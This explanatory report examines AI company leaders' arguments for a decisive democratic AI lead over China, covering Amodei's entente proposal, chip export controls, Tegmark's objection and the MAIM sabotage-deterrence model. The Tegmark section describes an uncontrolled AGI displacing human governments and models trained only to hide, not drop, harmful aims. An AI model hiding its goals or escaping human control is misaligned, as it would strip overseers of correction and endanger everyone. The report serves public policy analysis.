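# Frontier AI company leaders' arguments that democracies need a decisive AI security lead

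## What is claimed and what the terms mean

Since 2024, the heads of some leading AI companies have argued that AI will soon determine which countries hold military and economic power, and that democracies must therefore stay ahead of China and other autocracies in building it. Dario Amodei, chief executive and co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, has made this argument most often. Sam Altman, chief executive and co-founder of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a shorter version in July 2024. Both men run frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models. Google and Meta are also frontier AI companies. But according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented wide access to AI as the safeguard against a few companies and governments controlling the future.

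The idea is older than these statements. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Biden administration began restricting China's access to advanced chips partly because it believed the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) would gain irreversible dominance. The company heads added a date, a description of the technology and a list of things for governments to do.

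### The argument in five steps

The speakers do not number their premises, and they stress different parts of the case. Assembled from their various statements, it runs like this:

1. Powerful AI is near. Amodei and Pottinger (2025), in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, expected AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most sciences by 2027. A year later Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, put it as little as one or two years away, while allowing that it could take considerably longer. His main ground is the scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably as companies spend more computing power on training them.
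2. It will be the main source of military and economic power. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, imagines a nation with 100 million AI "geniuses" that assigns ten million to military strategy, ten million to drone manufacture, ten million to weapons research and so on. A rival three years behind, he suggests, might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War.
3. A lead in it may last. Each generation of AI helps to build the next one faster, so the country in front may pull further away: a self-reinforcing lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that this process had begun to speed up progress across the industry since roughly the summer of that year.
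4. An autocracy with that lead could dominate others. Countries without comparable AI could not defend themselves against it. It could also repress its own people more thoroughly, because rulers have so far needed human police and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which combines strong AI companies with autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.
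5. So democracies must lead. They should deny rivals advanced chips and the machines that make them, through export controls, and they should put AI to work in their own economies, armed forces and intelligence services. Amodei's version from 2024, the entente strategy, gives the task to a coalition of democracies.

The speakers' confidence in these claims varies. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* claims only that a lasting lead is possible, and says it is unclear whether a world in which only one side has powerful AI would last. Anthropic's later position paper, *2028* (2026), is more confident, saying that good policy might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months. Yet it also warns against the word "race", because the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won. That warning is in tension with the idea of locking in a lead. If a lead compounds, something like a finish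 line exists, and the next few years matter more than any that follow. If it doesn't, democracies would have to defend a gap of a year or two indefinitely, and the case for urgency is weaker.

Of the two dangers in the fourth step, conquest depends on the gap between an autocracy's AI and everyone else's, while repression at home depends on how good the autocracy's own AI is, regardless of what the Americans have. A two-year American lead would therefore delay repression by only about two years. Denying chips to autocracies affects both dangers, while racing ahead mainly affects the danger of conquest.

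### Powerful AI, and what it means to lead

Amodei set out what he means by powerful AI in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* and repeated the definition unchanged in The Adolescence of Technology. A model qualifies if it has these properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, among them biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It can do whatever a person working remotely can do, through text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access.
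- It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and completes them on its own, asking for clarification where it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computing resources that trained it can afterwards run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can pursue unrelated tasks or collaborate as people would.

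Amodei's summary phrase is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He calls it a country because of its scale. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people, and at a hundred times human speed, as much as a hundred million. He adds that the physical world or slow software may hold the copies back. This limit matters particularly for the military claim, because a fleet of drones takes factories, materials and testing as well as a good design, and Amodei's definition doesn't cover how quickly those would follow. He answers that AI could direct existing robots and speed up the design of new ones.

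An AI lead is the distance between one side's best AI and another's, measured in months or years of progress. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead over China at at least several months, and called such estimates uncertain. In the future the company hopes for, China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. A six-month lead is small while models improve slowly, but if AI begins to speed up its own development, six months could separate two very different levels of capability. The argument for a decisive lead therefore depends heavily on the claim about self-reinforcement.

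Companies and governments also have to use what they build. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for somewhat weaker models by deploying them faster in its economy and security services, and by selling cheap AI abroad. The fifth step therefore includes adoption as well as denial.

### Superiority is not disarmament

Phrases such as "dominance" and "commanding lead" run through the statements, and they cover several distinct military situations.

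Military superiority is the ability to win most fights against a rival, who may still be able to retaliate. A decisive advantage is a lead so large that the rival cannot successfully resist the leader's will. The 1991 Gulf War shows how military superiority can amount to a decisive advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher but not a company head, uses the war as his model of what an AI lead might do. A US-led coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his Situational Awareness, puts coalition losses at 292 dead and 31 tanks, and Iraqi losses at 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. The coalition had far better technology, including guided munitions, early stealth, and sensors that worked at night and in dust.

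Iraq had no nuclear weapons. If it had kept twenty nuclear missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, the coalition could still have won the same tank battles in 100 hours, but Iraq could have destroyed cities in reply. The coalition would have had military superiority without a decisive advantage, and very likely would not have attacked. Those missiles would have been a nuclear deterrent, meaning nuclear forces that an attacker expects to survive an attack and strike back, so that attacking is not worthwhile.

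To escape that threat, the coalition would have needed a disarming first strike, an attack that removes the rival's ability to retaliate. Such a strike must be almost completely successful. Destroying eighteen of twenty missiles would be enough to win almost any conventional battle, but it would leave two cities at risk. Evidence that AI makes for better drones, quicker planning or stronger cyberattacks therefore supports a claim of military superiority. To support a claim about disarming China, which does have nuclear weapons, the evidence must also show how the leader would find and destroy nearly every weapon or stop it from being used.

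The speakers seldom say which of these they mean. In January 2025, Amodei said the aim of export controls was to keep authoritarian countries from "military dominance". Anthropic describes an "overwhelming" American AI advantage as a deterrent to aggression. Neither statement makes clear whether the weaker side could still retaliate. The clearest exception is Amodei's January 2026 essay, where he doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against a "country of geniuses".

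### Why chips are the point where governments can act

A company needs skilled people, data, good methods and computing power ("compute") to train a frontier model. Governments struggle to keep the first three inside their borders because researchers move, data is easily copied and methods leak. Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods and frontier AI needs enormous numbers of them. Amodei estimated in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He argued that smugglers can hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but would find it hard to hide a hundred billion. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant "controllable" factor in whether China closes the gap. The word "controllable" limits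 the claim, since talent may matter as much but export licences don't cover it.

The supply chain adds to that control. The leading firms in chips, memory and chip-making machines, including Nvidia, TSMC, Samsung and ASML, are based in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. China cannot obtain the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and it struggles to make the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic, which campaigns for tighter controls, cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total output of computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that America would have about eleven times the compute of China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions.

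If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about fourfold each year, as Amodei guesses, a company with an eleventh of its rival's compute would need some 21 months to match what the rival can do today, and less if its own stock of chips grew meanwhile. That lead would fall within the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hopes for. The figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because a national total is a poor guide to the compute used in any single training run, and because companies also use chips for the experiments that yield better methods and for running the finished model for users. A chip shortage therefore means a weaker model, slower research and a smaller "country" of copies.

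Chinese companies still get access to American chips despite US export controls. Anthropic itself says Chinese models are close to American ones partly because of smuggled chips and Chinese companies' remote use of American chips in Southeast Asian datacenters. Remote use is legal because US law restricts only the sale of chips. Anthropic also cites distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one.

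### The statements and their audiences

Most of the argument comes from long personal essays on Amodei's website, in which he hedges and answers objections. By 2026 these were only loosely personal, since he released Policy on the AI Exponential with an Anthropic legislative proposal and thanked company staff and outside policy experts for comments on his drafts. He and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, also wrote a short op-ed to persuade newspaper readers and officials, and addressed it to the incoming administration. A formal submission responds to a government's request for advice and aims to get particular measures adopted. Like company papers and Senate testimony, it presents Anthropic's position as an institution.

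The same forecast can be stated differently in different types of document. Amodei summarises the forecast in his October 2024 essay as an earliest date, saying powerful AI could be one or two years away or much further off. When Anthropic cited that essay to the White House the following year, it said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. All the documents come from companies with money at stake, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares now trade publicly.

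The main statements, in order:

- 25 July 2024: Altman's op-ed in the *Washington Post*, which, as Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*, reported, sets "democratic" against "authoritarian" AI. It asks for stronger security, more infrastructure, a trade diplomacy for AI and new global norms, in the summary of The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future*.
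- October 2024: Amodei's personal essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, mostly about AI's benefits; EDRM's *Dario Amodei's Essay on AI, 'Machines of Loving Grace'* (2024) gives the date.
- 6 January 2025: the op-ed by Amodei and Pottinger in the *Wall Street Journal*.
- January 2025: Amodei's personal essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a response to new models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Willison (2025) linked to it on the 29th.
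- March 2025: formal submissions by OpenAI and Anthropic to the White House, which had asked for advice on an AI Action Plan.
- December 2025: Chhabra's Senate testimony for Anthropic.
- 26 January 2026: Amodei's personal essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Fortune (2026) covered the next day.
- 14 May 2026: Anthropic's company paper on two scenarios for 2028.
- June 2026: Amodei's personal essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*.
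- 27 July 2026: Amodei's call for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation, as Axios reported.
- September 2026: Amodei's personal essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asks companies to slow down. He still wants democracies to keep their lead over China, as Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reported.
- 30 November 2026: the sequel, dated by Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation and repeats that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

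## The entente proposal of October 2024

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about curing disease, treating mental illness and reducing poverty. The geopolitical argument takes up only a few paragraphs of the fourth part, "Peace and governance". Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies get ahead in powerful AI, turn the lead into military strength, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they support the coalition.

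He expects AI to improve health and relieve poverty almost as a matter of course, but sees "no strong reason" to think it will also advance democracy and peace, because in a conflict, unlike in medicine, both sides can use the technology. If anything, he thinks autocrats stand to gain, because AI should make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. He also doubts that progress brings freedom. American policymakers once expected trade to liberalise China, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama wrote of a final triumph of liberal democracy, but neither has happened. Even the internet, which seemed to favour democrats in the years of the Arab Spring, may have helped their opponents more.

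Amodei concludes that people will have to influence the outcome themselves, and that democracies need "the upper hand" when powerful AI arrives. He wants them to use it both to protect themselves from stronger autocracies and to prevent human rights abuses inside those autocracies. The second aim goes beyond defence because it requires some way to make other states change how they treat their citizens, even once nobody could attack the coalition.

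### The stick, the carrot and the isolated adversary

Amodei wants the coalition to gain a clear advantage, even if only a temporary one. It would do this by securing its own supply chain, "scaling quickly" (building bigger models and datacenters), and blocking or delaying adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment.

The coalition then uses AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which he calls the stick. He names no weapons and doesn't say which military tasks AI would perform. The carrot is an offer to share AI's benefits with more and more countries in exchange for their support for the coalition's strategy of promoting democracy. Elsewhere in the essay he says that within five to ten years of powerful AI, these benefits could make people in poor countries healthier than people in rich countries are today. In a "dream scenario", developing economies would also grow by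 20 percent a year.

He compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology in return for promises of peaceful use. Such sharing has a mixed record. India made the nuclear device it tested in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI may be easier to share safely, because a company can let foreigners use a model over the internet without handing it over, and can cut them off later. But recipients would then depend on the coalition, and some governments might prefer a weaker model under their own control.

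The coalition would isolate its adversaries gradually, as more countries join. Suppose ten countries now divide their trade and loyalty between America and China. The first few to join would gain medicines and growth, while China would lose customers and diplomatic support. Each additional member would make staying outside a worse option. Amodei hopes that the worst adversaries will eventually do better by accepting the same bargain as everyone else. They would stop competing with the democracies, and in return they would receive the benefits and avoid fighting "a superior foe".

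He calls the end state an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and Fukuyama's prediction looked right. Autocracies could no longer conquer, undermine or sabotage the democracies, which "may be able" to turn their superiority in AI into a durable advantage. He doesn't explain how a temporary lead would become durable. The lead might reinforce itself if AI helped build better AI, but in a footnote to the essay he expects that help to matter less than readers might imagine.

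Democracy would then spread within countries too. With the best AI, democracies could counter autocratic propaganda and give people everywhere sources of information that their rulers can't block. Amodei imagines every citizen carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević's government in Serbia. This part of the argument assumes that free information weakens dictators, a belief he has just questioned. He answers that this time dictators would lack the technical means to censor it.

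The same idea makes the bargain less attractive to the governments that most need persuading. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, might well prefer isolation to accepting medicines and economic growth from a coalition that meant to give Chinese citizens a tool for overthrowing the party.

### The RAND paper behind the name

In a footnote, Amodei says that "entente strategy" is the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research institute that advises the government on defence, and that the paper lays out roughly the strategy he describes. RAND does not appear to have published anything under that title, so outsiders can't check how much of the proposal came from RAND or whether RAND answered the questions his version leaves open.

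The nearest published text, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), came out two months after the essay and urged the United States to work with allies to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Its co-authors included Jason Matheny, RAND's president at the time, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. So people close to RAND held similar views, but later RAND publications are not built around the entente, and the footnote gives it little institutional authority. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) offered six archetypal strategies for the country to consider. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposed that America prepare for AI-enabled aggression and keep its long-term options open, whatever course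 the technology takes, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

### How firmly Amodei holds it, and what happens if a state refuses

Amodei is more certain of the goal than of the plan. He finds authoritarianism with powerful AI "too terrible to contemplate" and concludes, with little hedging, that democracies must be able to set the terms. The entente is only his "current guess" at the best way to do that. He expects it to be very difficult and to require "extraordinarily wise decisions" about the balance between carrot and stick. He says the triumph of liberal democracy is not guaranteed and "perhaps not even likely". His background is in biology and neuroscience, and he would like experts in other fields, including international relations, to write a better version of the essay. He set out to describe a world in which everything goes right, so he wasn't predicting that the coalition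 would succeed.

The plan's largest gap is that it doesn't say what the coalition would do if a state refused the bargain. If China still refused when the coalition's AI was two years ahead and most countries had joined, the coalition could keep China isolated and wait for it to change its mind, threaten force to extract concessions, or attack. Amodei's text is compatible with all three. His worry that autocracies might conquer or sabotage democracies is defensive, which suggests waiting. But he also expects adversaries to give in partly to avoid fighting a superior foe, and that only works if they believe the foe might fight.

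Apart from mentioning Atoms for Peace, this part of the essay does not discuss nuclear weapons. China has its own nuclear deterrent, so military superiority alone would not force it to accept the entente's terms. The phrase "eternal 1991" suggests that Amodei wasn't thinking of disarmament, since the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads that year and broke up without anyone attacking it. A military lead can also give a country little leverage. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, yet the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

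Readers sometimes group Amodei with writers who have gone further. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites his remark about a durable advantage in the same discussion as Leopold Aschenbrenner's claim that an AI lead would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. Amodei's 2024 essay contains no such claim, and the physical limits he places on intelligence suggest that military superiority would come slowly.

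Amodei also treats the democracies as a group that the rest of the world can trust with overwhelming force. The magazine Current Affairs, responding to a later essay in which he again recommended an entente, called this a "shockingly simplistic" division into good democracies and bad autocracies. Its writer objected in particular to strengthening the American military under the current president. Whoever is president, the coalition would have to stay democratic and use its power wisely for as long as its advantage lasts, and Amodei hopes the advantage will be durable.

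### Tegmark's objection: a race that nobody wins

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose research group has worked on AI safety since 2017, responded to the essay the same month. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) argues that the plan would harm the United States regardless of its aims. He does not dispute that a world led by democracies would be good.

He reads "scaling quickly" as racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). If the West races, he considers it virtually certain that China will too, and that both will cut corners on safety to save time.

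Tegmark expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to control it or align it, which means giving it goals that fit human interests and ensuring it keeps them. To show that AGI may be near, he cites the shortening forecasts of AI researchers and of Metaculus, a forecasting site whose users then expected a weak form of AGI in 2027. He argues that most alignment work has trained language models not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things, and compares this to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his opinions. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, tools and other programs, and thinks research on controlling such hybrids has barely begun.

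Tegmark argues that an AGI nobody controls would displace every human government, including the one that paid for it. He calls the race to build it a "suicide race" because both sides lose massively as soon as either finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. If that is right, America gains nothing by beating China to AGI, and China has no reason to want to win either. He adds that Amodei and Aschenbrenner can't dismiss the danger as fantasy, since they also accept that smarter-than-human AI could take over and merely predict that they will keep control.

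Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. Countries would develop it at full speed, subject to national safety standards like those for medicines and aircraft. He notes that regulators hold the failure rate of jet engines below 0.0001 percent an hour and the risk of a reactor meltdown below 0.0001 percent a year. A company would have to offer a comparable numerical guarantee before releasing an AGI, and the rules would also cover the development of AI that might prove uncontrollable. He thinks America and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest and could then press the rest of the world to follow, a result he calls a "detente".

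### The replies to Tegmark

Amodei's essay appeared first, so it contains no direct answer, and it mostly sets the problem of control aside. He writes that an aligned AI would not want to harm people, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". But he also thinks market forces make the basic development of AI look inevitable, while people can still do a lot about the risks. This is the beginning of a reply, because if someone will build powerful AI whatever America does, abstaining only changes who builds it. In January 2026 Amodei went further and called a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable", although by September he was asking companies to slow down. In a later post, Tegmark described a camp of AI safety researchers who reason that superintelligence is inevitable, so their own group had better build it.

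A simple calculation illustrates this reply. Suppose a world in which democracies control powerful AI has a value of 1, one in which an autocracy controls it has a value of 0.2, and one in which nobody does has a value of 0. Suppose also that a country that rushes to build it has a 30 percent chance of keeping control, and a country that doesn't rush has a 60 percent chance. If America races and wins, the expected value is 0.3. If America stands aside and China builds without rushing, it is 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.12. Racing has the higher expected value, even though it carries a 70 percent chance that nobody controls the AI.

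If the chances of keeping control are much worse, say 1 percent for a hurried builder and 10 percent for an unhurried one, racing is worth 0.01 and standing aside 0.02. The numbers are invented, but they show that racing makes sense only if the builder has a fair chance of controlling the AI despite the hurry and the rival won't stop. An agreement that both sides wait until they can control the technology would beat racing in either example, if it held. RAND (2025) has also modelled the race to AGI as a game in which each side weighs the advantage of being first against the risk.

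Readers of *The Hopium Wars* made the same point without the arithmetic. Tegmark had quoted the line from the film *WarGames* that the only winning move is not to play. One commenter replied that the winning move is instead to reach an agreement, and that governments have done badly at making treaties on nuclear weapons and the climate. Another asked what Tegmark would advise if China's leaders clearly wanted AGI as fast as possible. In that case, the commenter said, America would have to get there first, as in the entente, or hope that China changed its mind. But this commenter did not think the evidence showed that China was unwilling to cooperate, and wanted America to make a good-faith attempt at a verifiable agreement before giving up on one. The order matters because a country that races first and discovers the danger later will have to seek cooperation from a rival it has spent years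 trying to beat.

The commenter Noosphere89 raised a different disagreement, about which catastrophe to fear more. Noosphere89 wrote that Amodei puts the chance of disaster from AI at 5 to 25 percent, and suspected that he would put the chance of permanent authoritarianism, if nobody acts to prevent it, at 50 to 75 percent. The second range is the commenter's guess, but it would explain why someone who takes the loss of control seriously might race anyway.

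Another reader then pointed out that these two dangers are linked, because rulers can use AI to stay in power forever only if they control it. The chance of permanent authoritarianism is therefore the chance that humans keep control, multiplied by the chance of authoritarianism if they do. If the latter is 60 percent, someone who gives humans an 80 percent chance of keeping control will put permanent authoritarianism at 48 percent, while someone who gives them a 10 percent chance will put it at 6 percent. These two people could disagree about whether to race even if they agreed completely about the Chinese government.

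Tegmark replied that even a person who fears autocracy far more than extinction should not build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. He argued that both countries could keep improving AI they can control and remain under today's mutually assured destruction, where neither has an incentive to try to conquer the other. His argument depends on controllable AI leaving nuclear deterrence intact. But a system that only found submarines would count as a tool under his definition and could still threaten deterrence.

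Tegmark had also challenged his critics to produce a plan for control. Noosphere89 offered a sketch in which developers would train models on large sets of artificial examples of human values before the models became capable enough to deceive their evaluators. Tegmark objected that the plan came with no proofs and no numerical limits on the risk, which engineers must supply for aeroplanes and reactors. Noosphere89 thought that several imperfect safeguards together could be enough, even if many failed and only a few worked. The exchange left the possibility of control largely unsettled, since neither an untested sketch nor the lack of a proof is strong evidence.

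The tool AI proposal fared worse in the discussion. Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control, which makes it safe by definition. One reader complained that the strategy therefore amounts to building AI safely. Another warned that a harmless but very capable assistant could write the code for a harmful system if a user asked. Tegmark accepted that reasonable standards would have to ban fully unrestricted assistants. A third commenter asked where o1-preview, then a new OpenAI model, would fit, since nobody seemed able to give confident numerical guarantees about it or its successors. Rules that banned it would have closed off a main line of AI development in 2024. A country that adopted such rules alone would expect to fall behind, so the proposal also depends on what China does.

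Amodei's entente proposal depends on the coalition being able to control the AI it is rushing to build. His October 2024 essay assumes this without arguing for it.

### Sabotage as the answer to a bid for dominance

Rivals might stop a coalition from finishing its AI, even if the coalition could control it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would sabotage any state that bid for sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Eric Schmidt had co-signed the call for democratic advantage three months earlier. Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which supplies companies with training data, and later went to Meta to lead its AI work.

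They call their model Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It works like this:

1. A state starts a project that could give it dominance over all others through AI.
2. Its rivals can't accept either result. If the state loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it can threaten its rivals' survival.
3. The rivals are able to interfere. They can degrade training runs through covert operations and cyberattacks, and in the extreme case they can attack datacenters physically.
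4. The state knows this, expects to lose what it has invested, and doesn't make the attempt.

The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear deterrence between great powers. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack that everyone can see, sabotage under MAIM would have to be based on a forecast, before the feared AI exists. But disabling a datacenter is a far smaller act than destroying a city, so a rival may find the threat easier to believe.

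Hendrycks and colleagues think that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and that governments should work to keep it stable. They say each side should announce in advance how it would respond to specific actions. Countries should also put datacenters far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside them to avoid an attack by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues accept competition, and want states to adopt AI-enabled weapons, manufacture chips at home and keep advanced chips away from terrorists, but they warn against attempting a monopoly.

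Amodei's coalition would find it hard to avoid crossing that line. It seeks a clear advantage in AI and military superiority, and it wants its adversaries to give up competing. Officials in Beijing might see little difference between that and a bid for monopoly. The promise to share AI's benefits could weaken their motive for sabotage, but China would have to let the coalition get ahead first and trust it to share afterwards, when sabotage might no longer work.

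The motive for sabotage is that AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of AI advantage, which Amodei's essay does not. A state with "subnuclear dominance" can subdue its adversaries in most situations, but their nuclear forces still work. It might gain this dominance through next-generation drones, electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics, or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" can also escape nuclear retaliation and do as it likes with its rivals.

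"Superintelligence Strategy" suggests several ways a state could use AI to gain a monopoly on power. New sensing might make the ocean "transparent" and reveal where nuclear submarines are. AI might pinpoint mobile missile launchers, or generate deceptions so elaborate that a government no longer knows what is happening. Missile defences might stop whatever the rival still managed to fire. The paper presents these as possibilities and doesn't estimate how likely they are. It also says that sole possession of superintelligence might make a nation as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. A government that believed this about its enemy would have reason to act while it still could, without waiting for better evidence.

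### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Critics of MAIM worry most about escalation. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), a blog's assessment of the RAND work on riding out the race, Frelinger and Mueller reject MAIM because preventive attacks on AI infrastructure could themselves set off a catastrophic conflict. A missile strike on a datacenter in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power, which might retaliate. The risk is greater because a rival that fears acting too late has a reason to strike early, before anyone can be sure what the project would have produced.

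A threat also deters best when everyone knows what would trigger it. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves through many training runs and small discoveries, and the same datacenter can serve hospitals one week and weapons designers the next. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this, listing defining escalation thresholds, surveilling rival projects and updating verification methods among their "wicked problems", open-ended problems that no purely technical fix will solve. Yet MAIM needs at least rough answers to all of them, because it can't deter a state that doesn't know which actions would trigger a response.

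Sabotage may also cause a shorter delay than the model requires. An attack destroys machines, but the engineers keep their knowledge and can store copies of the AI model elsewhere. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which wrecked about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced the machines and continued enriching uranium. It also didn't go to war over the attack, which offers some support for the idea that states can sabotage one another covertly without disaster. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the case is a poor guide to what America or China would do.

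Defenders of MAIM can answer that even an imperfect threat is enough if it makes a bid for dominance look not worth attempting, and that a rival has many covert ways to interfere short of missiles. This is plausible for a reckless project far ahead of all others, but less plausible for a coalition whose lead grows by a month or two each year, because no single step would seem to a rival worth the risk of an attack.

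Export controls, Amodei's way of holding a rival back, avoid most of these dangers because they involve no bombing, but they still carry risks. Hendrycks and colleagues note that chip production is concentrated in Taiwan, where rising tensions could have far-reaching consequences. If China can't buy advanced chips, it has more reason to want the island's factories, or to want its rivals to lose them.

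## The January 2025 argument that export controls decide who leads

In his October 2024 essay, Amodei listed chip restrictions as one of several measures. By January 2025 he was arguing that they would decide whether democracies led. He made the case first with Pottinger in the *Wall Street Journal*, then alone later that month, after a Chinese company had given critics of the controls their best evidence yet.

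In the op-ed, Amodei and Pottinger wrote that the first nations to build powerful AI would gain a strategic advantage, and that American success could "extend American military pre-eminence". They thought the controls were working because the head of a leading Chinese AI company had recently called the embargo on high-end chips his main obstacle. But China was using shell companies to set up datacenters in countries that could still import the chips. Amodei and Pottinger wanted Washington to supply such datacenters only if they met verifiable security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts. They also wanted it to track exported hardware and keep the largest datacenters in the United States and its closest partners.

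Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. DeepSeek said that training V3, the model R1 was built on, had cost about $6 million. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's releases made the export controls "even more existentially important", even though the low training cost made restricting China's access to chips look pointless.

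### Why a cheap model did not weaken the case

Amodei starts from the scaling laws. In his invented example, a $1 million model solves 20 percent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Engineers keep finding ways to get more out of each dollar, so after a discovery that doubles efficiency, a $5 million model solves 40 percent. Because smarter models are so valuable, companies put the savings into training them, and spend as much as before or more.

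By this reckoning, V3's $6 million training cost was not unusual. Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models that were seven to ten months older. He estimated that ordinary progress over that time would cut costs by a factor of three or four, and that V3's weaker performance accounted for another factor of two. A training cost one-eighth of the American figure would therefore have been on trend. $6 million is one-eighth of $48 million, which is consistent with the "a few $10M's" that his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost to train.

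Amodei found R1 even less impressive. Its extra ability came from reinforcement learning, a second stage of training that rewards a model for reaching correct answers. The method was new and companies had spent little on it, so raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million produced large gains. For a short time several companies could build a good reasoning model, but he expected that to end once this stage cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

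The $6 million also covered only one training run. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Hopper-generation Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion, which Amodei guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. So DeepSeek had shown that China's engineers were very good, but not that a company could do without chips. Chips matter more if a lack of skill won't hold China back.

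DeepSeek had obtained some chips in breach of the controls, though fewer than the total suggests. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that perhaps 10,000 of the chips were H100s, which someone must have smuggled or bought through a front company. Others were H800s, which had slower connections between chips to comply with the 2022 rules and were legal until Washington banned them in October 2023. The rest were H20s, which were still legal but which Amodei wanted to ban. He took the mixture as a sign that the rules were adapting, since without them DeepSeek would have bought only H100s. That is a reasonable inference about one company's chips, but it is weak evidence that the controls slow China's AI, because he would presumably have counted a poor DeepSeek model in their favour too.

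More efficient training also weakens the controls over time. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, as Amodei guesses, a model that needs a million chips to train in 2027 would need about 62,500 in 2029, not many more than DeepSeek reportedly had in early 2025. Controls that stop a million chips but let tens of thousands through would then delay China by about two years. Amodei seems to accept this, since he told ChinaTalk that a gap of more than two years "isn't feasible".

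### The bipolar and unipolar worlds

Amodei thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would require millions of chips. He thought several American companies would have that many, but it was an open question whether China would too.

If it did, there would be a "bipolar world" in which both countries had powerful AI. Amodei doubts that this would stay balanced. He thinks China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, which, combined with its large industrial base, might give it a commanding lead in everything. For example, if both countries' AI designed the same drone, but China could build a million a year and America a hundred thousand, China would have a large advantage in an air war.

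If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a while. In this "unipolar world" they might take a long-lasting lead. Amodei considers well-enforced export controls the only way to keep millions of chips out of China, and therefore the most important influence on whether the world becomes unipolar.

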